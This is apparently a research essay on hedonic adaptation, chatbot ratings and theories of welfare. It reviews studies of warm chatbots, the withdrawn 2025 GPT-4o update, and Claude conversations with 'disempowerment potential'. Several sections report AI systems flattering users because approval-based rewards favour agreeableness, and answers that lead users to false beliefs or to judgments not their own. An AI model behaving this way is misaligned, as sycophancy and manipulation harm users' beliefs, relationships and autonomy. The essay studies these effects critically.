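The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census. For four weeks, they talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, to emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, people rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session, with a follow-up survey about a month later.

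In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from rising ratings of the reserved versions.

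The two-line rule predicts this pattern if people start out with a standard somewhere between the two kinds of chatbot. That is plausible, because Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 existing models, and the median one released in 2025 matched a setting of 0.28. Under the rule, a fall in the gap from 11 points to 4 over 19 steps implies an adaptation rate of about 5% per session, which halves the gap about every 13 sessions. After another 20 sessions, about 1.4 points would be left. But if part of the pleasure never fades, the gap might instead level off at 3 or 4 points. Kirk and colleagues summarised the month with straight lines, which can't distinguish these two possibilities.

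The opposite trends also rule out a rescaling in which everyone became stricter, because both sets of ratings would then have fallen. Each group could still have adjusted its standard to the chatbot it knew. But the mood lift that people reported after talking to the warm versions also faded over the month, which suggests that feelings changed as well as standards.

The other measures did not all move in the same direction:

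| Measure (0–100) | Average lead of relationship-seeking versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |

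Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the pleasant qualities of the warm versions while their judgment of usefulness stayed the same. The evidence about usefulness is weaker than it looks, because people rated the two kinds of chatbot equally helpful, so there was no difference that could have shrunk. A fair test would need one assistant that was more helpful than another. Helpfulness ratings were also not always stable. In emotional conversations they fell by 0.28 points per session relative to political ones, or more than 5 points over the month.

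### Liking less and wanting more

Participants grew more attached to their chatbots even as they enjoyed the warm versions less. At the end of the month, they could say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. People who had used a relationship-seeking version also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points, while a single session had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

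Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the drive to repeat it. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person joins this group for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a reserved one. Noisy weekly answers would put some people in the group by chance, so the difference between the versions is more informative than the 23%.

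Because of this split, a company that tracks how often users return might see the warm versions keep their lead, while one that tracks ratings would see the lead shrink. In Kahneman's terms, return visits are closer to decision utility, and ratings after each conversation are closer to experienced utility.

Kirk and colleagues found no health benefit that either signal could have revealed. They combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and well-being into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between the warm and reserved versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06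 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics.

The last result doesn't show that emotional conversations did harm. Compared with people who had only one session, those who talked about emotions every day were no worse off, and those who talked about politics were somewhat better off. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to trials, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

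The most useful finding for a developer is that first-session ratings overstated the warm versions' appeal almost threefold compared with ratings a month later. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end, so the early ratings were right about the direction. The most popular setting was +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less.

Four weeks is too short to show whether the remaining lead disappears or whether the attachment lasts. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so part of it may be an ordinary reaction to that loss. The researchers also paid people to have short conversations, and 91% of those who started completed the month. Outside an experiment, bored users leave, so ratings may hold up better simply because those users no longer give any.

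### When the chatbot becomes the standard

Talking to a chatbot can also change how people judge their interactions with other people. In a three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared people who talked to a flattering chatbot with people who talked to a neutral one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions and turned to the chatbot for advice more often, but the time they spent with other people did not change significantly.

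Lottery winners in a 1978 study took less pleasure in everyday events than their neighbours did. Similarly, if a chatbot that always agrees becomes people's reference point for conversation, talking to a friend who sometimes disagrees will seem like a loss. Ratings of the chatbot can't capture this harm, because it appears in how people rate their friends.

Participants in the same study felt slightly more understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and the increase was steeper with the flattering version. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, feeling understood declined. The two studies changed different things about the chatbot and asked different questions, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. In the three-week study, mood and other reactions to the conversations stayed flat or declined slightly, which is closer to what Kirk and colleagues found.

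Past experience with one chatbot also affects how people see the next. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people who already used an AI companion a plain chatbot to talk to once a week. At first, participants saw the new chatbot differently from their own companion, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week. Their views of their own companion also predicted how they saw the new one.

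So a test in the first week may partly measure unfamiliarity. But the plain chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, so it also had more context each week. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, and those who never came to like the chatbot may have been the most likely to leave.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI first attributed the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback. It later described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

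Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it launched the update because users in its small trial liked it. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it completely on Monday.

Thumbs data therefore contributed to the problem, but OpenAI does not say how much. It is also unclear whether adaptation played any part. Three days is little time for people to enjoy flattery and then tire of it. Compared with the trial users, the wider public may have included more people who disliked flattery from the start or who used the chatbot for more serious matters. Distinguishing these explanations would require ratings from the same users on successive days, which OpenAI did not publish. The episode is better evidence that users'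 approval can reward agreeableness than that their approval fades over time.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 6–7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, long enough for it to become normal to users.

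The protest can be read as a reaction to a loss from a reference point. Suppose GPT-4o scores 70 for warmth and 50 for reasoning, while GPT-5 scores 50 and 80. A newcomer who adds the two scores would prefer GPT-5, by 130 to 120. A long-standing user, who judges GPT-5 against GPT-4o, experiences a gain of 30 in reasoning and a loss of 20 in warmth. With Tversky and Kahneman's loss weight of 2.25, and ignoring the curvature of the value function, the loss counts as 45 and the change feels like −15. With the lower estimate of 1.31, the loss counts as 26.2 and the change feels like a slight gain of 3.8.

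Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described dependence on it for work, and 6% did both. The posts support at least four other readings:

- GPT-5 was worse at what these users needed. Many called it less creative and less reliable for complex work. If so, newcomers should have been disappointed too.
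- Users had invested in GPT-4o. They had learned its quirks and built prompts and routines around it, so any replacement would have cost them time, even one that was better in every way.
- Users had lost a particular companion. One wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Someone who loses a friend isn't comparing two levels of friendliness, and a warmer stranger would not make up for the loss.
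- Users resented having no choice. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also made claims about rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of the others. In the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", the share was 52%.

These readings can all be true at once, even for the same person. A larger collection of posts, in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), is similarly mixed. About 30% of the posts its researchers could classify concerned either experiences with GPT-4o or OpenAI's response and trustworthiness, and another 11% were about collective action. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found both grief and ordinary complaints about performance among Japanese and English comments. One English commenter thought the new model was better at some tasks but behind its competitors at others.

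*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) used a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models to test the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold. It concluded that the newer models were just as empathetic. If so, the change users noticed must have come from something else, such as tone, or from what they had come to expect. However, assessors who rate transcripts don't share the users' history with GPT-4o, so they can't measure how the switch felt.

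Unlike the other explanations, reference dependence predicts that people who had never used GPT-4o would be content with GPT-5, and that the protesters' disappointment would fade as they got used to it. Lai's nine days of posts can't be used to test either prediction. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and users who were indifferent or pleased had little reason to post under that hashtag.

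### Approval before regret

A rating may also be high because the user has not yet seen the consequences of an answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

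Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three types. The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
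|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs, borrowed judgments or misaligned actions | Higher |
| The user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| The user had made judgments that weren't their own | Much lower |
| The user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

In some cases in the last row, people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them. Most people who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they saw no reason to regret it.

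The contrast suggests that approval depends on what the user knows at the time, but part of the contrast follows from the method. The classifiers often recognised the last two kinds of harm by the user's regret, and people who express regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-up. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show that the same person approved first and regretted it later. It also doesn't show how those users would have rated a more cautious answer.

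The reward model in the study was less biased than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for high scores did little to change the share of disempowering answers. Training directly on users' thumbs ratings could increase that share, but the study did not test this.

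### A year with AI companions

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study here. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. Of the 331 who continued, 217 described their chatbots at least partly as companions, up from 173 at the start.

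People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later, and continued heavy use was weakly associated with lower well-being. Users who started one standard deviation above average in intensity had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, counting only the part of the difference linked to continued use. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, and after accounting for this, Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between heavy use and well-being.

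Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so loneliness could just as well have led people to chatbots. Dropout is another problem, because 63% of the original users did not return. Those who returned had lower well-being and used chatbots less at the start, and a statistical correction can adjust only for differences the researchers measured.

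Even so, the study casts doubt on the common check of whether users come back. Han and colleagues defended heart reactions as a training signal partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to return. But among Character.AI users, the people who kept coming back were, if anything, slightly worse off. Whether or not a chatbot causes harm, continued use doesn't show that it is good for someone.

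### Rising expectations of AI

AI systems also improve from year to year, which might raise everyone's standards together. Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, argue that this has created a "satisfaction gap", in which capabilities grow much faster than users' satisfaction. They propose that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of capability and passes through stages of excitement, declining returns, stability and occasional revival. The paper is a perspective piece, and its abstract reports no original measurements.

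A logarithmic curve also isn't the same thing as adaptation. On such a curve, each doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction, and that amount stays as long as the capability does instead of fading. Under the two-line rule, if quality rises by g in every period, the signal changes as follows:

s_(t+1) = (1 − a) × s_t + g

The rating settles at g/a. If quality improves by 1 point per month and a = 0.1, users eventually give a steady 10, whether the assistant's quality is 50 or 500. If progress slows to half a point per month, their ratings drift down to 5 although the assistant is still improving. Adaptation therefore predicts flat ratings during years of rapid progress, and falling ratings might mean only that progress has slowed.

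A survey at one point in time can't confirm this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found similar satisfaction across several AI chat services, and people who paid for ChatGPT were not significantly more satisfied than free users (averages of 3.87 and 3.72). The paper's explanation is that satisfaction depends on the underlying model rather than the premium features, but paying users may also expect more. Dissatisfied users also tend to leave, which moves every service's average towards the same high level.

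The best design so far keeps the models fixed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines the common complaint that a chatbot has got worse since its release. This is sometimes true because companies change models without changing their names. The paper cites a comparison of two versions of ChatGPT's model, released three months apart in 2023, that found differences on several tasks. To rule out such changes, it uses 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change. The voters did not know which models they were judging, and the researchers could follow the same voters over time.

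This rules out two common explanations for falling ratings. The models can't have got worse, and new, stricter voters can't affect a comparison of each voter with their own earlier votes. According to the paper's title, people's standards rose. Choices between two answers could not have shown this, because the same standard applies to both answers and cancels out. The evidence has to come from judgments of whether the answers were good enough.

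Voters may also become harsher because they ask harder questions as they learn what chatbots can do, and an unchanged model answers those questions less well. Their standards would then be the same as before. Researchers could distinguish higher standards from harder questions by asking the same voters to re-rate stored answers.

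## What adaptation implies about welfare

Even proof that users really do enjoy an assistant less than they used to wouldn't show whether they are worse off, because that depends on what welfare is. The main theories differ on how well off people are after they have adapted, and economists and philosophers have debated these theories mostly using cases of illness and deprivation.

### Patients who feel well but want a cure

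People with a colostomy, whose waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag, report moods similar to everyone else's. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study that asked such patients to imagine they had ten years to live and say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months. In an older study of people on dialysis, many would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

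The time trade-off method measures the value of time with a health condition relative to time in good health. If 102 healthy months are as good as 120 months with a colostomy, then a month with a colostomy is worth 102/120, or 85%, of a healthy month. If we judged by mood alone, we would value it at nearly 100%.

Ubel's team tested whether patients feel worse than they admit by phoning people with Parkinson's disease and asking about their life satisfaction. Half heard that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half that it came from university researchers surveying the area. The two groups' answers did not differ. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people reported their mood when a device beeped at random times over a week, and the two groups differed only slightly. Loewenstein and Ubel accept that rescaling affects some answers but conclude that most of the adaptation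 is real. If so, better measurement won't remove the conflict between how these patients feel and what they would give up to be healthy.

### Adding up the moments

Jeremy Bentham thought that policy should aim at happiness, which he understood as pleasure and the absence of pain. Kahneman gave this idea a precise form under the name "objective happiness". If u(t) is how good or bad a person feels at time t, their objective happiness over a period is:

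H = ∫ u(t) dt

*Welfare as Happiness*, by Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur, also judges how well a life goes by aggregating the happiness of its moments. Suppose someone's mood rises from 6 to 8 for a year after they move house and then returns to 6. On this view, they gain two points for one year, and after that the house adds nothing to their welfare, even if it is as good as ever.

On this view, the colostomy patients are making a mistake. If their mood would be the same with or without the colostomy, giving up 18 months of life means giving up 15% of their remaining happiness for nothing. Such mistakes are plausible. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* that people underestimate adaptation and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. In a talk reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs.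 Experience*, Kahneman attributes this to people imagining the transition into a condition rather than the condition itself. Patients already know what a colostomy is like, but they may be picturing the relief of getting rid of it instead of the ordinary months that would follow.

A record of people's feelings can reveal mistakes that a record of their choices can't, because if welfare is whatever people choose, nobody can choose badly. With a standard based on feelings, we can also compare a person's welfare before and after their preferences change, and find, for example, that addiction has made them less happy.

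The main objection is that some things seem to matter even after people have got used to them. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that if people adapted completely to paralysis, a government that cared only about how people feel from moment to moment would have little reason to prevent spinal injuries. The survey evidence suggests that adaptation to disability is usually partial, so such a government would still count some lasting harm, though probably less than the patients do.

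People also care about features of a life that a sum of its moments leaves out. One experiment described two patients who both die after 30 days in intensive care. Their lives differ only in that final month, when one patient has more pain, less control, less say in treatment and less support for the family. Participants chose how much shorter the other patient's life would have to be for the two lives to seem equally good. When the final months differed in all four respects, the median answer was 8.3 months. If the better final month is at most as good as an ordinary one, adding up moments gives this answer only if the worse month is at least seven times as bad as an ordinary month is good. Some deaths may be that bad, but it seems more likely that people want a good ending for its own sake.

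Kahneman also came to have doubts. In a 2018 interview with Amir Mandel, he said that most people care more about being satisfied with the story of their lives, and that he had developed tools to measure something most people aren't interested in.

### What people would choose

Kimball and Willis trust choices instead, and their practical standard for one person's welfare is "well-informed, thoughtful, revealed preference". Someone who buys a car has made a mistake if they wrongly believe it uses little petrol, or if they would change their mind on learning that after a year an expensive car feels much like a cheap one. But a buyer who knows that the thrill will fade, and still wants the car because it gets them to work reliably, has made no mistake, since it is up to each person how much a feeling matters.

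Faded happiness is therefore weak evidence that a benefit has gone. Kimball and Willis mention parents who work long hours at a gruelling job to pay for their children's education, and people who knowingly sacrifice happiness for ambition and would do it again. They also use migration to argue that life in rich countries has improved even though reported happiness has not risen. Many migrants leave close communities for a country where they have low status and may not speak the language, yet Kimball and Willis see no sign of widespread regret among those who manage to bring their families. However, people who expect to regret moving are less likely to move, so migrants' choices can't be generalized to everyone.

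If we take the patients' answers at face value, the colostomy has reduced the value of their remaining lives by 15%. An experiment by Ubel's team makes it harder to dismiss such answers as a failure to foresee adaptation. The team asked participants to recall good and bad events from their past and consider how their feelings about those events had changed. In an earlier study, this exercise had led people to rate the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly. But in the new experiment, it did not significantly change how many years of life participants would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, amputation, a colostomy or chronic pain.

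Information doesn't always lead to good choices, though. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a hypothetical choice between two operations for colon cancer:

| Operation | Cured without complications | Cured with a complication | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Second | 80% | 4% | 16% |

The complications were a colostomy, chronic diarrhoea, occasional abdominal pain and a wound that takes a year to heal. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each of these to death, so nearly everyone should have chosen the second operation, but most chose the first. The researchers tried several ways of correcting the error, with little success. If people can't reliably make such a simple choice when they have all the facts, it will often be hard to find out what they would choose if they were well informed and thought carefully.

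A second difficulty is that parents who wear themselves out for their children may be choosing what is best for the children and worse for themselves. Kimball and Willis count both the children's good and the parents' own as part of the parents' utility, but the parents' welfare concerns only their own lives. The philosopher Daniel Hausman therefore defends a weaker claim, that choices are evidence of welfare when people are well informed and choosing for their own benefit.

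### When people stop wanting more

The colostomy patients have got used to their condition but still want to be rid of it, while other people stop wanting anything better. For example, a woman whose family never let her learn to read or earn her own money might be cheerful, and might decline lessons because she sees no use for them. Neither her mood nor her choices would then suggest that anything is wrong.

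Philosophers call preferences like hers adaptive preferences. Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) report that Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum see such adaptation as self-abnegation, in which people fit their hopes to conditions they ought not to accept. Sen and Nussbaum propose judging welfare partly by capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be, and by that standard the woman is deprived regardless of how she feels.

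This view also explains the patients' answers. Kidney failure limits what patients can do, and they may care about the options they lost even if they are content with those that remain. We can detect this loss from their choices without an objective standard, but we need one for people like the woman in the example, whose choices have adapted along with their feelings.

It is hard to decide what belongs on the list and who may overrule the person concerned. Disability is the hardest case. Klausen and colleagues discuss people who see their disability as part of who they are, especially if they were born with it. Telling them that they are deprived and have merely got used to it might be both insulting and wrong. David Enoch suggests looking at how a preference arose and distrusting it if the person did not form it autonomously enough. This test would distinguish someone who turned down lessons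 after trying them from someone who was never allowed to try. But Enoch expects people to disagree about which preferences pass it.

### Can it be right to stop being happy?

Fading happiness may show that people cope well or that they measure their lives badly, but it might also be the correct response. Philosophers say that an emotion is fitting when its object merits it. It is fitting to fear that a cancer has spread, but not to fear a house spider. Similarly, it seems fitting to be happy to the extent that your circumstances are good. If a marriage is as good as it was on the wedding day but the couple are less happy, then by this standard either they were too happy then or they are not happy enough now.

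Gregory (2026), in *Take in Your Hen*, argues that neither has to be true. The title comes from a children's story in which an old woman thinks her house is too small. A wise man tells her to bring in her hen, goat, pig and cow, and then to take them all out again. She ends up delighted with the same house.

Gregory's argument is that happiness has an upper limit but goodness doesn't. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100, and a person's circumstances vary between 5 and 10 units of goodness. We then have to decide which circumstances merit full happiness:

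- The best possible ones: there is no best, and any finite amount of goodness is 0% of an unlimited scale, so nobody should ever be happy.
- A paradise worth 1,000 units: this person should never be more than 1% happy, whatever happens.
- The life of a medieval labourer, worth 2 units: this person should always be almost perfectly happy and hardly notice a failed romance.

None of these is plausible, so Gregory concludes that the level that merits full happiness must change with a person's circumstances. Clean water might merit 80% happiness when it first arrives and 55% once it has become normal. Rayo and Becker reached a similar result about evolution, since an instrument with a limited range is useful only if it is continually re-centred.

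Gregory thinks adaptation should also be fairly quick, because someone who is still near the top of the scale from a wedding can't respond properly to further good news. But adaptation shouldn't be instant, because a very brief joy hardly counts as a response. The same reasoning applies to misfortune, so a person with arthritis may fittingly become less sad about the condition even though it is as bad as before.

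If this is right, the patients are consistent, because their ordinary mood fits a condition they have had for years and their wish for a cure reflects how bad the condition still is. Gregory doesn't claim that all adaptation is appropriate, and he separates whether a feeling is fitting from whether it benefits anyone. Grief at a funeral, for example, is fitting but still makes the day worse. Someone who measures welfare by adding up how good each moment feels could therefore accept the whole argument. It gives a good reason not to treat happiness as a measure of circumstances, but it doesn't show that circumstances matter to welfare apart from how they make people feel.

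### Several processes under one name

Participants in the debate may also be treating several kinds of adaptation as one. Klausen and colleagues distinguish eight ways a person's well-being can recover after something bad happens. People may become numb to it, keep it from affecting their overall judgment, shake it off, put it in perspective, develop new preferences or habits of thought, or make it part of their identity. They may also prevent further bad experiences, or other people may shield them from such experiences.

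Which items are objectionable depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist may think that people who suffer every day but judge that their lives are going well are deceiving themselves. Sen and Nussbaum would probably object to getting over setbacks, forming new preferences and the other changes of attitude. Someone who equates welfare with satisfied preferences can accept all eight items, and would reject only a mere change of words.

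Klausen and colleagues argue that no type of adaptation is good or bad in itself. They interviewed older people in care, one of whom said a mobility scooter had saved his life because it let him visit old friends in town. A Bosnian woman remembered cooking her first meal as a child and being frightened when her mother screamed at her. She now thinks she had every reason to be proud, and her new view seems more accurate. But a person who decides they never deserved any better might go through a similar mental process with a much worse result.

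Getting a scooter is not really adaptation, because it removed part of the cause of the man's unhappiness. But the example supports their practical point, because a happiness survey would record the same recovery whether he had got a scooter or stopped caring about his friends.

They favour a theory in which feelings, preferences, values and perhaps objective goods all contribute to welfare, and the weight of each depends on the others. Loewenstein and Ubel also want to combine measures. For personal decisions, such as whether to have an operation, they suggest that doctors tell patients how people in each condition actually feel from moment to moment, then let the patients choose on whatever grounds they like. For public decisions, a random sample of citizens could learn the same facts from experts, discuss them at length and propose a policy. This approach avoids the worst errors of each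 measure. However, it gives no rule for weighing an unchanged mood against a wish to give up 18 months of life, so two well-run panels could reach opposite conclusions.

### Gains and losses as welfare or as bias

Economists face a narrower version of the problem when people judge outcomes against a reference point. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) leave open whether feelings of gain and loss should count toward welfare. They represent the answer with a parameter and work out which conclusions depend on its value.

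In the model, which Reck and Seibold set out in a 2023 working paper, a person buys an amount x of some good at price p and spends the rest of an income z on other things. Welfare is:

w = u(x) + z − p × x + π × v(x, r)

Here u(x) is the value of the good apart from any comparison, v(x, r) is the gain or loss relative to the reference point r, and π is the weight on v in welfare. People always choose as if π were 1, which is correct if feelings of gain or loss are real welfare. If those feelings are a bias, π is 0 and people choose badly.

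Suppose x restaurant lunches a month are worth 10x − x²/2 dollars to someone, and each costs $4. Six lunches would be best. But this person is used to ten, and each lunch short of ten feels like a loss of $2, so they buy eight. A government could respond with a tax of $2 per lunch and return the revenue as a fixed payment, or it could somehow get the person to regard six lunches as normal:

| Policy | Lunches | Value minus cost | Feeling of loss | Welfare if π = 0 | Welfare if π = 1 |
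|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 | −4 | 16 | 12 |
| Tax | 6 | 18 | −8 | 18 | 10 |
| Lower reference point | 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

(Income is left out because it is the same in every row.) If the feeling of loss is a bias, the tax is good because it stops the person from buying too many lunches, but if the feeling is real welfare, the tax is bad because it makes them feel more deprived. Lowering the reference point helps in both cases.

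Reck and Seibold prove that this contrast holds more generally. Without the curvature of prospect theory's value function, π never changes whether a shift in the reference point is good or bad, only how good or bad it is. Whether the shift is good or bad depends on the form of the gain–loss feelings. When people are loss averse about only one good, a lower reference point is never worse, but when they are loss averse about several goods, it can do harm. The one-good result should make us cautious, since it would seem to justify an assistant that keeps users happy by teaching them to expect little.

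Reck and Seibold apply the model to retirement in Germany, where the normal retirement age was 65 for most of the people they studied. Workers born in 1946 were about thirty times as likely to retire in the month they reached that age as a smooth pattern would predict, although the pension rules rewarded working longer. Reck and Seibold infer that people feel work beyond the normal age as a loss of leisure. Raising the normal age therefore lowers the reference point for leisure.

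In a 2025 presentation of the results, Reck and Seibold compare two simulated reforms that would both delay retirement by an average of four and a half months. One raises the normal age from 65 to 66. The other raises the pension bonus for each year of later retirement from 6% to 10.4%. These are the total effects on welfare per retiree:

| Reform | If gain–loss feelings are a bias (π = 0) | If they are real welfare (π = 1) |
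|---|---|---|
| Normal age raised to 66 | +€7,600 | +€8,700 |
| Larger bonus for later retirement | +€8,200 | −€500 |

Whether the bonus is a good policy depends almost entirely on π. The bonus corrects reluctance to work past 65 if that reluctance is a bias, but if it is a real cost, the bonus pays people to bear a further €8,700 of it. Raising the normal age looks good in both cases, mainly because it saves the pension system about €10,000 per retiree. Workers lose about €2,400 on average if π is 0 and €1,300 if it is 1, because the reform also cuts their pensions.

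Taken literally, the simplest version of the model implies that the normal retirement age should be set as high as possible. But raising it would do harm if people also felt a strong enough loss when their income was lower than normal. Reck and Seibold estimate that about 13% of those who retire exactly at the normal age would otherwise have retired earlier, which suggests that people do feel some loss of this kind.

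We cannot infer π from any pension data, because people behave the same way whatever its value. Theories of welfare give some guidance. For a hedonist, π depends on whether losses really hurt. Kermer and colleagues found that losses hurt less than people expect, but Reck and Seibold cite later research suggesting that the pain is real. For Kimball and Willis, π would depend on whether people still wanted to avoid the loss after thinking it through.

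### When momentary satisfaction is a good target

The case for targeting momentary satisfaction is strongest if welfare is the sum of felt moments. But *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) proposes two conditions for judging an extended experience by that sum. The measurement has to capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and the experience has to be independent of any others it might be combined with.

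Adaptation often breaks the second condition, because a superb experience can make the next ordinary one less enjoyable. The total therefore has to cover the whole period in which an experience affects feelings, including feelings about other things. It also has to add up feelings rather than judgments against a rising standard. A single rating after each use meets none of these requirements.

If welfare is what people would choose when well informed, momentary satisfaction is a good target for things people already know well and want mainly for the feeling they give, such as music. It is a poorer target for other things, because elation soon fades and baseline mood is only one of the things people care about.

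If welfare is judged by an objective standard, satisfaction is a reasonable guide to it among people who already have the important things and know what the alternatives are, but we can't tell from satisfaction who those people are.

π determines whether a disappointed user's rating should count in full. If disappointment is a real loss, a developer can use the rating as it stands, but must then accept that lowering users' expectations really benefits them. If disappointment is a bias, the developer must first remove the reference point's effect from the rating.

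These conditions are easiest to meet for short experiences with few after-effects. Someone who enjoys a film this evening would probably choose it again, and watching it would conflict with few lists of objective goods. The conditions are harder to meet for a health condition someone has lived with for years, because that person can be in a good mood every day and still be willing to give up 18 months of life to be rid of it.

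## Correcting the signal or choosing another target

When momentary satisfaction is a poor target, developers can try to infer from ratings how good the service was. They can also change what they ask and when, or train on a different standard.

### Working backwards from ratings

Under the two-line rule, the reference point moves by a fixed share of each rating. Anyone who knows that share, the adaptation rate a, can add up the movements and put back what adaptation has taken away:

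q_t − r_1 = s_t + a × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_(t−1))

The left-hand side is quality relative to the reference point the person started with. Take the user whose assistant improved from 50 to 60 and who gave ratings of 10, 5 and 2.5. The true rate was 0.5, so the third period gives 2.5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10, which is correct. A developer who assumes a different rate gets a different history:

| Assumed adaptation rate | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
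|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 12.5 | 13.75 |

Each row could describe a real user. A user with a rate of 0.25 would give the same ratings of 10, 5 and 2.5 if the assistant's quality went from 60 to 57.5 to 56.25. These ratings therefore fit an assistant that is getting worse, staying the same or getting better.

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a wrong assumed rate. If quality stays at 60, the ratings eventually add up to 20, so a developer who assumes a rate of 0.25 estimates a gain of 5, half the true gain. Small biases in a user's ratings also accumulate. If a polite user adds 2 points to every rating and the rate is 0.5, the corrected figure is 22 points too high by the 21st rating. The formula also needs a rating for every period, but most chatbot messages get none.

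In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result about choices. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with the right planner. Someone who always buys tea may want tea and choose well, or may hate tea and choose as badly as possible.

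Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reveal what a person wants, because the explanation with the wants reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and just buys tea is simpler than any realistic account of human wants and biases. They assume that the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't show which explanation is right. A machine that picks the wrong reward function may do great harm. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

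An equivalent argument applies to ratings. Any history of quality can fit them, because subtracting the ratings from it gives a history of reference points that explains them. Preferring the simplest explanation would even give the wrong answer in the example above, since the simplest explanation of 10, 5 and 2.5 is that nobody adapts and the assistant is getting worse.

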